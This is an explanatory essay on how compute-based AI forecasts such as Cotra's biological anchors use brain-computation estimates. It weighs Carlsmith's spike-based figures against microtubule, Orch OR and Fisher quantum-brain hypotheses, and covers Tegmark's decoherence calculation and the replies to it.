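# How forecasters should weight contested scientific hypotheses that move estimates by orders of magnitude

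## What does a compute-based AI forecast need to know about the brain?

Compute-based forecasters estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability by treating computing power, or "compute", as the scarce resource. They estimate how much compute an AI with that ability would need, then work out the year in which some company or government could afford that much. They can estimate affordability by extrapolating trends in chip prices and spending. The compute requirement is harder to estimate because nobody has built such an AI. Many forecasters have therefore tried to work out how much computation the human brain performs, since the brain can already do what they want AI to do.

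The best-known forecast of this sort is called "biological anchors". In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) tried to estimate when someone could train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose impact on the world would be at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. For the brain itself, she relied on Joseph Carlsmith, her colleague at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and set out the evidence on how much computing power would be enough to do what a brain does.

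### The units

A FLOP, or floating point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. The number of FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP/s, the number of FLOP per second, measures its speed. Estimates of the brain's computing power are in FLOP/s.

The compute needed to produce an AI is measured in FLOP, because most of it goes into training. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's plain-language account of Cotra's method, describes training as "a massive amount of trial-and-error" in which a neural network starts in a random state and works through a very large number of examples, with an algorithm adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) after each one. The total FLOP used in this process is the training compute, and it is far more than using the finished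 system takes. ResNet-152, an image classifier that Carlsmith uses as an example, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more.

Estimates in this field differ by factors of thousands or billions, so forecasters work on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. The ordinary average of 10^13 and 10^17 is about 5 × 10^16, and it would hardly change if the lower figure were a thousand times smaller. Averaging the exponents instead gives 10^15 and weights both figures equally. Cotra's distribution for the compute that a transformative model would take spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to the critique *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. On an ordinary scale, everything except the top of that range would be too close to zero to tell apart.

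Forecasters also have to put probabilities on claims that are simply true or false, such as "matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s". These probabilities are credences, which express how confident a person is in a claim. Nobody can check them by counting how often the claim comes true.

### From the brain to a date

The forecaster starts with the brain's FLOP/s and infers from it the compute needed to train an AI that could match the brain. She then projects how fast the compute available to AI developers will grow, to find the date when it will reach that requirement.

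The simplest way to estimate training compute from the brain is to treat growing up as training. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra included a version of this estimate among the six "anchors" she combined. According to a guide to her report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, she thought the raw figure was far too low, in part because the things people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature.

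She put more weight on a route that runs through the known behaviour of neural networks. She first set the speed of the future model at about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central figure for the brain, as an allowance for how sophisticated the designs of 2020 seemed. She then used this formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much data as a person handles in one second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. That might be about a second for predicting the next word of a text and years for running a research programme. P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants that describe how much more data a bigger network needs, so training takes K × P^α stretches of experience, each H subjective seconds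 long. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and her median for training compute ranges from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP depending on its value.

The brain's speed, F, enters this formula twice, once directly and once through the number of parameters. Cotra assumed that parameters rise in step with F, at roughly one for every 30 FLOP/s, because existing networks keep a fairly steady ratio between the two. Multiplying F by ten therefore multiplies training compute by 10^(1+α). If α is 0.8, a tenfold error in the brain estimate becomes an error of about 63-fold, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, in training compute. The assumption of a steady ratio is open to question, and Cotra observed that an engineer could design a program that does a lot of computation with few parameters.

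On the supply side, forecasters count effective compute. A later forecasting model from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) defines this as software multiplied by physical compute, so one FLOP run with 2025 software may be worth ten run with 2020 software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it in essentially the same way, as physical training compute times the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. Physical compute grows when chips get cheaper or developers spend more on them.

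### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that mostly receive signals, and a long fibre called an axon that carries signals away. The axon splits at its far end and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses.

Pumps in the neuron's membrane maintain different concentrations of certain ions on its two sides, which produces a voltage. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush through and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can trigger the release of chemicals (neurotransmitters) that cross a narrow gap and push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. Neuroscientists often summarize the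 expected size of the push as a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, which is one way a brain learns.

Textbooks give less attention to the brain's other ways of processing information. Neurons also release chemicals that drift through surrounding tissue, some pairs of neurons exchange current directly, and non-neuronal cells called glia may contribute too. Carlsmith's interviews left him with the impression that understanding of how the brain processes information is "extremely limited". His example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions.

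### The spike-based estimate

Carlsmith based his main estimate on signalling between cells. He reasoned that a process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the neuron sends out, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the chemistry. Anyone who thinks the brain computes vastly more than he estimated has to either reject that reasoning or hold that reproducing the signals itself takes an enormous amount of computation.

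He then needed three numbers, the first of which was the number of synapses in the brain. Neurons have on average somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10^14 to 10^15 in total. The count remains rough because researchers can see synapses only with an electron microscope, and synapses begin to decay soon after death.

Carlsmith put the average firing rate of neurons at 0.1 to 1 spike a second. Several older estimates used 100, which he thought much too high, although some neurons can fire faster than that. Recordings from living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second, and these may overstate the average because electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells. Carlsmith gave most weight to energy use. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie's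 own estimate for the cortex was 0.16, or 0.94 when he chose assumptions that understate the energy a spike uses. Multiplying Carlsmith's range by the number of synapses gives 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals at synapses each second.

The last quantity to estimate is how much computation each spike arriving at a synapse represents. A minimal model needs one FLOP, to add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. It needs no multiplication, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition can also be less precise than a standard 32-bit FLOP, since one study Carlsmith consulted found evidence for about 4.7 bits of information per synapse and others found evidence for fewer. In real synapses, the effect of a spike builds and fades over milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allots 40 FLOP to capture the shape of that response. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How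 Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), allows two extra orders of magnitude for such complications, giving a range of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike.

At the low end, 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes a second × 1 FLOP per spike gives 10^13 FLOP/s. At the high end, 10^15 synapses × 1 spike a second × 100 FLOPs per spike gives 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith separately allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each neuron's firing decisions, which happens to give the same range over 10^11 neurons. He thought learning would probably fit within that range too, and that other signalling mechanisms would not add much, because each is slower than spiking, less precise in space, rarer, or less clearly relevant to the tasks the brain performs.

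If neurons really fire ten times a second, the top of the range rises by only one order of magnitude. The estimate could be further off if it is wrong to assume that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. A simulation that updated every synapse a thousand times a second would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the FLOP per update. The earlier literature doesn't offer much independent support. Carlsmith lists many published estimates of the same general type, mostly between 10^12 and 10^17, and remarks that they are right or wrong together, since they differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they use.

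### Carlsmith's four methods and his verdict

The spike-based estimate applies what Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method, which works out how much computation it would take to model the brain's machinery in enough detail to reproduce its performance. His functional method starts from a part of the nervous system whose job computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. The limit method puts a ceiling on the computation needed by combining the brain's energy budget of about 20 watts with the minimum energy physically required to erase information. The communication method, which he treats only briefly, uses the speed at which the brain moves information to estimate how much computing it could usefully do.

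Carlsmith's estimates from the functional method ranged from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on which piece of the nervous system he scaled up and what he counted as reproducing it. He trusted this method less than the mechanistic method. Weighing all the evidence, he concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the probability that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

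Carlsmith estimates how much compute would be enough to match the brain. He compares this to planning a bridge by studying the only other bridge on the river. Counting its bricks can show that 100,000 are enough, but a cleverer design might use far fewer. His figures are therefore a loose upper bound on the compute required, and he found the arguments for smaller numbers stronger than those for larger ones. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates, that the field has no consensus, and that he is a philosopher, not a neuroscientist.

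Forecasters also cannot tell from the figure when anyone will build such a system. In 2020 a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 already ran at around 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about a billion dollars, ran at 4 × 10^17. By Carlsmith's estimates, machines fast enough to run a brain-sized model already existed. Developers lacked the compute to train one, and Cotra's forecast estimates when they will have it.

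### What an order of magnitude is worth in years

If effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, a requirement that is k orders of magnitude higher is met k / log10(g) years later. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two values of g. Cotra's 2020 assumptions implied growth of 3.6-fold a year. Data for 2020 to 2025 show 10.7-fold, the product of 3.6-fold growth in physical compute (which matches Cotra's total by coincidence) and 3.0-fold growth from better algorithms, much more than she had expected from algorithms.

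| Annual growth in effective compute | One order of magnitude | Four | Twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (2020-era assumption) | 1.8 years | 7.2 years | 21.6 years |
| 10.7-fold (measured, 2020–2025) | 1.0 year | 3.9 years | 11.7 years |

A crude forecast can start from GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train. One of Cotra's middle cases centres on 3 × 10^34 FLOP, 11.5 orders of magnitude more. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it reaches that level in about 2040, and if it grows 10.7-fold a year, in about 2031. Cotra's own median was later, 2052, partly because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and eventually level off.

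The table holds only while growth continues. Cotra assumed that developers would never spend more than 1% of the largest economy's output on a training run, and that the price of compute would stop falling after about six further orders of magnitude. Beyond limits like these, an extra order of magnitude can't be converted into years, because compute may never grow that much. Gaining twelve orders of magnitude at the measured rate would require increasing physical compute about three million-fold, on top of twelve years of algorithmic gains at full speed. If physical compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving 3.0-fold a year, one order of magnitude would take 2.1 years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines a similar rate of algorithmic progress, about 3.5-fold a year, with OpenAI's projections of its own spending to estimate how much delay a compute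 slowdown would cause.

The rate could also be higher. The usual threefold yearly figure for algorithms rests on data from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold per year for models from 2023 to 2025. At that pace, algorithms alone would offset an order of magnitude in seven to ten months. But matching an existing capability is easier than reaching it first, so the figure may not apply to a capability that no AI has yet shown.

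All these conversions apply to training compute. The brain's computing speed enters Cotra's neural-network formula twice, so raising the estimate of that speed by twelve orders of magnitude could raise the estimate of training compute by more than twenty.

Disputes within the spike-based range therefore shift the forecast by only a few years either way, which is tolerable. A hypothesis is harder to handle when the forecaster thinks it almost certainly false but it would raise the compute estimate by many orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's credence of under 10% for requirements above 10^21 FLOP/s leaves open how far above they might lie, and the literature he reviews includes much higher figures. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a simulation tracking the states of the brain's protein complexes would take 10^27 FLOP/s, and one tracking single molecules 10^43. Suppose a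 forecaster puts 99% of her credence on 10^15 and 1% on a theory that requires 10^27. The arithmetic mean, weighted by her credences, is 10^25, a number that neither view supports and that comes almost entirely from the theory she rejects. Changing her 1% to 0.1% would divide the mean by ten, and she would struggle to name any evidence that favours one of those credences over the other. If she leaves the theory out altogether, she is forecasting as though her credence in it were zero rather than small.

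## How much computation would the microtubule and quantum-brain hypotheses imply?

Some of the literature on microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells, gives a figure of 10^27 operations a second for the brain. Forecasters usually see this figure alongside orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), a theory of consciousness that the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose proposed in the 1990s. But the figure requires only that microtubules act as ordinary, non-quantum computers, which Hameroff was already modelling in the 1980s. Orch OR adds the claims that microtubules perform quantum computation and that the mind does something no computer can do. A forecaster can accept the classical claim and reject the other two, and the three claims affect a compute estimate very differently.

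### Switching in microtubules

A microtubule is a hollow cylinder about 25 nanometres across, with a wall made of 13 columns of a peanut-shaped protein called tubulin. Microtubules give cells their shape, act as tracks for proteins that haul cargo, and separate the chromosomes when a cell divides. Neurons don't divide, so their microtubules can stay in place indefinitely. Those in the dendrites and cell body are short, interconnected and point in mixed directions. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) argue in *Consciousness in the universe* that this arrangement suits learning and memory.

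Each tubulin has a dipole, meaning that one end is slightly more positive than the other. If the dipole can point in two directions, they can stand for 0 and 1. The dipoles of the tubulin's six neighbours in the microtubule wall push and pull on it, so its next state depends on theirs. A grid whose cells update this way is a cellular automaton, and some very simple cellular automata can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

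Hameroff and Penrose estimate that each neuron has 10^9 tubulins, each switching 10^7 times a second, which gives 10^16 operations a second per neuron. They note that conventional estimates give 10^16 for the entire brain, but they don't calculate a whole-brain total. Multiplying their figure by 10^11 neurons gives 10^27, twelve orders of magnitude above Carlsmith's central figure.

An essay called *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe* explicitly states the total of 10^27, but bases it on 10^7 tubulins per neuron switching 10^9 times a second. Both inputs differ from the 2014 values by a factor of a hundred, in opposite directions, so the totals match only by coincidence. Using the larger value of each input gives 10^29, and using the smaller gives 10^25.

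The tubulin count can be checked by weight. A tubulin weighs about 110,000 times as much as a hydrogen atom, so 10^9 in each neuron would come to about 18 grams in the whole brain, and 10^7 to about 0.2 grams. Tubulin is one of the more abundant proteins in a brain that weighs about 1.4 kilograms, so the higher count looks closer to the truth, but the lower one has been common. Mureika's *Implications for cognitive quantum computation and decoherence limits* uses it, and *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, gives figures that imply it.

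The switching rate is much less certain. Rates of 10^9 per second match simulations that advance in nanosecond steps. The more recent 10^7 matches measurements by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan, which found that single microtubules conduct electricity far better under alternating current at certain frequencies, including some around 10 megahertz. These conduction measurements don't establish that individual tubulins flip between two states at that rate, or that each flip depends on its neighbours in a way that computes anything.

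The total also depends on how many FLOP it takes to simulate each switch. A program that calculated the combined pull of six neighbours with ordinary arithmetic might need ten FLOP per update, while one that looked up the answer in a small table would need fewer. The choice changes the total by about one order of magnitude, much less than the uncertainty in the rate.

The difference between capacity and use matters more. Hameroff and Penrose call their figure a "potential" capacity, and it assumes that every tubulin switches at full speed all the time. Computation in microtubules would have to influence the rest of the brain to affect behaviour, and they suggest several ways it could. Microtubules might shift the voltage at which a neuron fires, which would help explain why that threshold varies from spike to spike in awake animals. They might also guide the delivery of materials to synapses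 and so affect learning. Neither route obviously needs 10^16 operations a second.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, object that if neurons had such a huge internal capacity, a large brain would seem unnecessary, especially as neurons use so much energy. Hameroff and Penrose's figures give one neuron the capacity they estimate for the whole brain on the conventional view. Hameroff and Penrose can reply that *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, swims, finds food and mates without synapses, and they think its internal skeleton does the processing. This is evidence for some computation inside cells, but it gives no reason to think the amount is anywhere near 10^16 operations a second. Carlsmith left microtubule dynamics out of his main discussion.

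### Counting other molecules

Other researchers have reached large figures in the same way, by counting a small component of the brain and multiplying by a rate. Sandberg and Bostrom collected several of these estimates, including 10^28 FLOP/s from a 2006 publication by Jack Tuszynski, a physicist who has worked with Hameroff. Tuszynski assumed that microtubules hold about 10^19 bytes and switch on a nanosecond timescale, and one operation per byte per nanosecond gives that total.

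Sandberg and Bostrom report an estimate of 10^23 FLOP/s from the philosopher Paul Thagard. His 2002 paper, *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, mainly makes a qualitative argument that cognitive scientists treat the brain as an electrical computer and neglect its chemistry, including the proteins that process signals inside cells and the hormones that change how neurons behave. Sandberg and Bostrom's entry for him lists up to 10^17 protein molecules as computing elements, which implies about a million operations per second from each. That number is too low to include all the brain's proteins, since 10^17 proteins as heavy as tubulin would weigh only 18 milligrams. Correcting it would raise his total by several orders of magnitude, unless most proteins do no computing.

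Each of these figures depends on which component the researcher decided to count, and none of them measures how much computation the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom show how much that choice can change the result. They estimated what it would take to emulate a particular brain, meaning to copy its internal workings closely enough that the copy behaves like the original. They listed eleven levels of detail and, for most of them, multiplied the number of items to track by the FLOP per item and the time steps per second.

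| Level | What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| 4 | Individual spikes and synapses | 10^18 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in small compartments of each neuron | 10^22 |
| 6 | The above, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 |
| 7 | The above, plus concentrations of proteins | 10^26 |
| 8 | The above, plus the states of protein complexes | 10^27 |
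| 9 | The above, plus where the complexes are | 10^30 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 10^43 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions within and between molecules | No figure |

The two highest levels of abstraction, which represent only brain regions or information-processing modules, have no FLOP/s figure either. The entries are rough. For example, the inputs for level 4 multiply to 10^19, but Sandberg and Bostrom list 10^18.

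Level 8 has the same total as the microtubule calculation, 10^27 operations a second, and the same factors, 10^20 items and 10^7 operations a second for each. This is another coincidence, because the factors count different things. At level 8, the 10^20 items are states of a thousand kinds of protein in 10^16 tiny compartments, and the 10^7 is a thousand FLOP in each of ten thousand time steps. The matching totals are therefore not independent support for 10^27.

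The table also isn't evidence that the lower levels matter. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that below some scale the details stop mattering, just as someone emulating a computer can track its bits and ignore the currents in its transistors. When they polled the experts at a 2007 workshop, the consensus was that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6, which is 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two participants thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, until people understood the brain well enough to simplify the emulation. Even the consensus range is mostly above Carlsmith's, partly because he only required a machine that performs the brain's tasks by any means, which is easier than emulating the brain.

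### What Orch OR adds

In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being here and being there. An equation due to Erwin Schrödinger describes how superpositions change, smoothly and predictably. Yet whenever anyone measures the particle, they find it in one place, and which place is a matter of chance. Physicists disagree about why. Penrose proposes that the superposition really does collapse, that it would do so with nobody looking, and that gravity is the reason. Mass curves space and time, so an object in two places at once would have to produce two different curvatures. He thinks this situation is unstable and can last only for an average time

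τ ≈ ħ / E_G

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For one object in two places, E_G is the energy needed to pull the two copies apart against their gravitational attraction. Heavier objects have a larger E_G and collapse sooner. Mureika calculates that a single proton or neutron in two adjacent positions would stay in superposition for around 10^15 seconds, or tens of millions of years, while a speck of dust in two places a hundredth of a millimetre apart would collapse in well under 10^-16 seconds.

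Hameroff and Penrose apply this to tubulin. In their model, each tubulin acts as a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, which can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. As signals arrive at a neuron's dendrites, more of its tubulins join a shared superposition and compute together. When E_G is large enough, the whole superposition collapses. Each tubulin settles into one state, those states influence whether the neuron fires, and the collapse itself is a moment of conscious experience. They think collapses happen throughout nature, but that only organised, or "orchestrated", ones amount to consciousness. *Orchestrated reduction of quantum coherence in brain microtubules*, their original paper, had the superposition growing for up to 500 milliseconds before each collapse.

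The formula gives the number of tubulins this requires. Brain waves linked to consciousness often run at about 40 cycles a second, and setting τ to the length of one cycle, 25 milliseconds, makes E_G about 4 × 10^-33 joules. Hameroff and Penrose suppose that each carbon nucleus in a tubulin shifts by about its own size. Each nucleus then contributes roughly 10^-47 joules, so the superposition needs about 4 × 10^14 nuclei. At some 9,000 carbon-sized nuclei per tubulin, that is 4 × 10^10 tubulins, within about a factor of two of their figure of 2 × 10^10. If 0.1% of the tubulins in each neuron took part, about 20,000 neurons would be enough.

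In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose added a variant in which τ could be as short as 10^-8 seconds, and the 40-cycle rhythm is the slow beat between two much faster vibrations. The superposition would then have to survive for only about a ten-millionth of a second, but it would have to spread over about 10^9 neurons. They call all these numbers "extremely rough".

The 10^27 calculation counts tubulins as ordinary bits with definite values, so every step would still hold if Penrose were wrong about gravity and no superposition ever formed in a brain.

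### The cost of simulating qubits

If microtubules do perform quantum computation, simulating them on an ordinary computer is difficult in a different way. Ten bits can be described with ten numbers, each 0 or 1, but ten qubits generally take 2^10, or 1,024, numbers, one for each combination of values the qubits could have, because the superposition can include every combination at once. Each added qubit doubles the count, so fifty qubits need about 10^15 numbers and three hundred need more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

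Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the brain contains 10^16 microtubules. If each stored a single qubit and all of them formed one system, a classical computer would need 2^(10^16) bits to emulate it, which they call physically intractable. If the quantum states stayed inside individual cells, the brain would be a network of 10^11 quantum computers with 130,000 qubits each. Emulating even one of these on a classical computer would require 2^130,000 numbers, a figure with about 39,000 digits. If each of Hameroff and Penrose's 2 × 10^10 tubulins were a qubit, the figure would have about six billion digits.

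These figures assume the most general method of simulation, which tracks the full quantum state. Weakly linked qubits can take much less computation to simulate, and a superposition that keeps collapsing never reaches full complexity. The number of qubits is also uncertain. Adams and Petruccione (2019), in *Quantum effects in the brain*, describe how Hameroff and Penrose changed their account of the qubit from a tubulin with two shapes to electrical dipoles in certain rings of atoms, and later to magnetic dipoles. In the newer versions, a path that winds through many tubulins may act as one qubit, so there would be fewer qubits.

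An engineer could also use a quantum computer, in which case FLOP/s would be the wrong unit. Sandberg and Bostrom think emulation would be harder but still possible with the right quantum computer. A classical computer could match a quantum computer's results without simulating it if a good classical method exists for the same problem. The best-known tasks on which quantum computers have an advantage are factoring large numbers and searching unsorted lists, and people are bad at both. Hameroff and Penrose say they use the term "quantum computation" loosely, and they don't specify an algorithm, so we can't tell what a classical computer would have to do to get the same results.

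A forecaster therefore can't replace 10^27 with a single larger quantum estimate. The computation required could range from modest to physically impossible, depending on how many qubits there are, how strongly they interact and what they compute. It also depends on whether superposition survives in a warm brain, which most critics doubt because contact with the surroundings should destroy it (decoherence).

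### Fisher's nuclear spins

In 2015, the physicist Matthew Fisher proposed a quantum mechanism that doesn't involve microtubules. His qubits are the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, which behave like tiny magnets and are unusually well isolated from their surroundings. Cells store energy in molecules that contain phosphorus. Fisher suggests that when an enzyme splits one of these molecules in two, the phosphorus nuclei in the two halves can be left entangled, meaning that measurements on them are correlated in a way classical physics can't reproduce. In his proposal, the halves then join clusters of calcium and phosphate called Posner molecules, which protect the nuclei.

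Neurons would take up these clusters at their synapses. When clusters inside a neuron bind together and break up, they release calcium, which makes the neuron more likely to release neurotransmitter. Whether two clusters bind depends on the state of their nuclei, so entangled clusters in two different neurons could correlate the neurons' activity.

There is no agreed FLOP/s figure for Fisher's proposal. Calculating one would require knowing how many Posner molecules a neuron contains, how many of them are entangled with others and how often they bind. Since the mechanism doesn't involve tubulin, a forecaster should give it a separate credence from Orch OR. An experiment that ruled out quantum states in microtubules would not count against Fisher's proposal, and confirming his proposal would not support Orch OR.

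### The claim that no computer can do what the mind does

Penrose first looked for quantum effects in the brain because of an argument about mathematics, which he set out in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that for any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that can't be proved within the system. Penrose argues that a mathematician who understands the system can still see that the statement is true. Because she can do this for any such system, he concludes that her understanding can't consist of following mechanical rules, so no computer could reproduce it.

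Many logicians reject this argument. The mathematician can see that the statement is true only if she knows that the system is consistent. If her own reasoning followed a very complicated set of rules, she might not know what the rules were, let alone whether they were consistent. So Gödel's theorem is compatible with human reasoning being mechanical.

Penrose looked for a non-computable process in physics, and the only serious candidate he found was the collapse of superpositions. Quantum computation alone isn't enough, because an ordinary computer can solve any problem a quantum computer can, though it may take longer. In Orch OR, the tubulins therefore compute algorithmically until the collapse. In standard quantum theory the outcome of a collapse is random, but Hameroff and Penrose think that in an organised collapse, an unknown physical law that no algorithm can reproduce influences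 the outcome.

If Hameroff and Penrose are right, no number of FLOP/s is enough. They call the earlier classical models of microtubules, which produced the 10^27 figure, a "dead-end" for explaining consciousness, because they never thought the missing ingredient was more computation. Using 10^27 as the compute requirement under Orch OR therefore attributes to them a view they reject.

A forecaster can still account for the claim by giving it a probability. Sandberg and Bostrom's project assumes that either a computer can in principle compute what the brain does, or whatever it can't compute makes no difference to behaviour. A forecaster who gives that assumption a 99% chance of being true leaves a 1% chance that no amount of compute would be enough, and she can't turn that 1% into a FLOP/s estimate. She would also have to decide which abilities depend on non-computable processes. Hameroff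 and Penrose allow that much complex behaviour happens without consciousness, on "auto-pilot", but they don't say which tasks would need those processes.

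## How strong is the case against quantum computation in the brain?

Orch OR requires billions of tubulins to share a superposition for long enough to compute something. The superposition must last 25 milliseconds in the main version of the theory and about a ten-millionth of a second in the 2014 variant. The usual objection is that decoherence would end it far sooner, because a neuron is full of warm, salty water. This objection depends on estimates of how quickly decoherence happens, which physicists have argued about since 1999.

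### Tegmark's calculation

*The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) contains the estimate that critics of Orch OR usually cite. Tegmark, a physicist, explains decoherence with a tiny grain floating in water, in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. The first water molecule to hit the grain bounces off differently depending on where the grain is. For practical purposes this ends the superposition, though the collision hardly slows the grain. Tegmark thought that people who expected large superpositions to survive in brain tissue had missed that a system can lose its superposition at once while losing almost no energy to its surroundings.

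Tegmark first considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, with about a million sodium ions on both sides of its membrane at once. Collisions with other ions or with water would destroy this superposition in about 10^-20 seconds, and electrical forces from more distant ions would do so in about 10^-19. Orch OR doesn't use superpositions of this kind, so these times, the shortest in the paper, don't apply to it.

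For microtubules, Tegmark borrowed a model in which the tubulins' dipoles point one way along part of the tube and the opposite way along the rest. The boundary is a kink a few tubulins wide that can travel along the tube. It carries a charge of about 940 electron charges, because calcium ions attach to the tube wall. Tegmark supposed that the kink was in two places at once. A nearby ion would feel a different force in each case, so its motion would come to depend on where the kink was. The time this takes is roughly

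τ ≈ a³ √(mkT) / (C N q² s)

Here a is the distance to the nearest ion, m is the ion's mass, kT is the thermal energy at body temperature, C is Coulomb's constant, N is the number of charges in the kink, q is the charge of an electron and s is the distance between the kink's two positions. Setting a and s to about the tube's width of 24 nanometres, and N to about 1,000, gives a decoherence time of 10^-13 seconds. Tegmark left out collisions with water and the effect of about a thousand other ions slightly further away, both of which would shorten this time.

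The kink needs about 5 × 10^-7 seconds to cross a short microtubule, and Tegmark put the timescales of brain processes at 10^-3 to 10^-1 seconds. The superposition would be gone long before either amount of time had passed. He concluded that people who simulate neural networks need not change their methods. At most, quantum mechanics would add some randomness, which a random number generator can supply.

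He also argued that an undiscovered quantum process with a very long coherence time wouldn't help, because it would decohere as soon as it influenced the neurons. That argument works against a superposition of two conscious experiences but is weaker against quantum computation, because a quantum computer also loses its superposition when someone reads the answer, after it has finished computing.

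### The reply from Hameroff's side

Hagan and colleagues, including Hameroff, objected that no supporter of Orch OR had proposed a superposed kink. They put Orch OR's assumptions into a modified version of Tegmark's formula.

| Assumption | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is in superposition | A travelling kink | The shape of a tubulin |
| Distance between the two states | At least 24 nanometres | The width of an atomic nucleus |
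| Source of the electric field | A net charge | Tubulin's dipole |
| Distance to the nearest ion | 26 nanometres | 14 nanometres |
| Weakening of the field by the surroundings | None | Tenfold |
| Coherence time | 10^-13 seconds | 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds |

About seven of the eight or nine orders of magnitude they gained come from the distance they assumed between the two states. They reason that Penrose's collapse depends on gravitational energy, and that moving a nucleus by its own width already supplies most of the energy that moving it further would. This shows how small a shift could be and still cause collapse, but not how far tubulin's atoms actually shift. According to *Conscious active inference II* (Wiest and Puniani, 2025), Hameroff and Penrose's 1996 calculation had tubulin move by 0.2 nanometres when it changed shape, which is tens of thousands of times the width of a nucleus.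 Over that range the gravitational energy barely changes, while the electrical disturbance grows in proportion to the distance. Putting 0.2 nanometres into the modified formula cuts the coherence time to about a billionth of a second. The 2014 version of Orch OR does assume a shift the width of a nucleus, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

Using a dipole is reasonable because tubulin's charges attract ions of the opposite sign, which cancel most of its field within about a nanometre. But Hagan and colleagues used the dipole of a single tubulin, and Orch OR requires at least 10^9 tubulins in one superposition, each disturbing its own ions. If those disturbances are independent, the formula's derivation implies that the coherence time should be divided by the square root of the number of tubulins. For 10^9 tubulins, this reduces 10^-4 seconds to about 3 × 10^-9 seconds.

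The revised time also falls outside the range in which Tegmark's formula holds. He derived the formula by assuming that coherence disappears before anything else has time to change. Hagan and colleagues object that this assumption fails at 10^-5 seconds, but their own figure comes from the same derivation, so the objection applies to it too.

They still needed coherence to last a thousand times longer to reach the tens of milliseconds that Orch OR then required. For this they turned to actin, a protein that can form a gel around microtubules, and to the ordered layers of water on protein surfaces. In their account, the gel and ordered water shield a zone hundreds of nanometres wide while a bundle of microtubules computes, and the gel then liquefies so that the result can reach the rest of the cell. Coherence time rises with at least the cube of the distance to the nearest ion, so a zone ten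 times wider extends it to between 10^-2 and 10^-1 seconds.

The gel argument is the weakest step. The neutron-scattering studies cited for it found several layers of ordered water and several more of partly ordered water, a few nanometres in total. Small ions pass easily through the pores of a gel. The gel argument also requires that there be no ions within a nanometre of the tubulin, but the argument for using a dipole relied on a layer of ions there.

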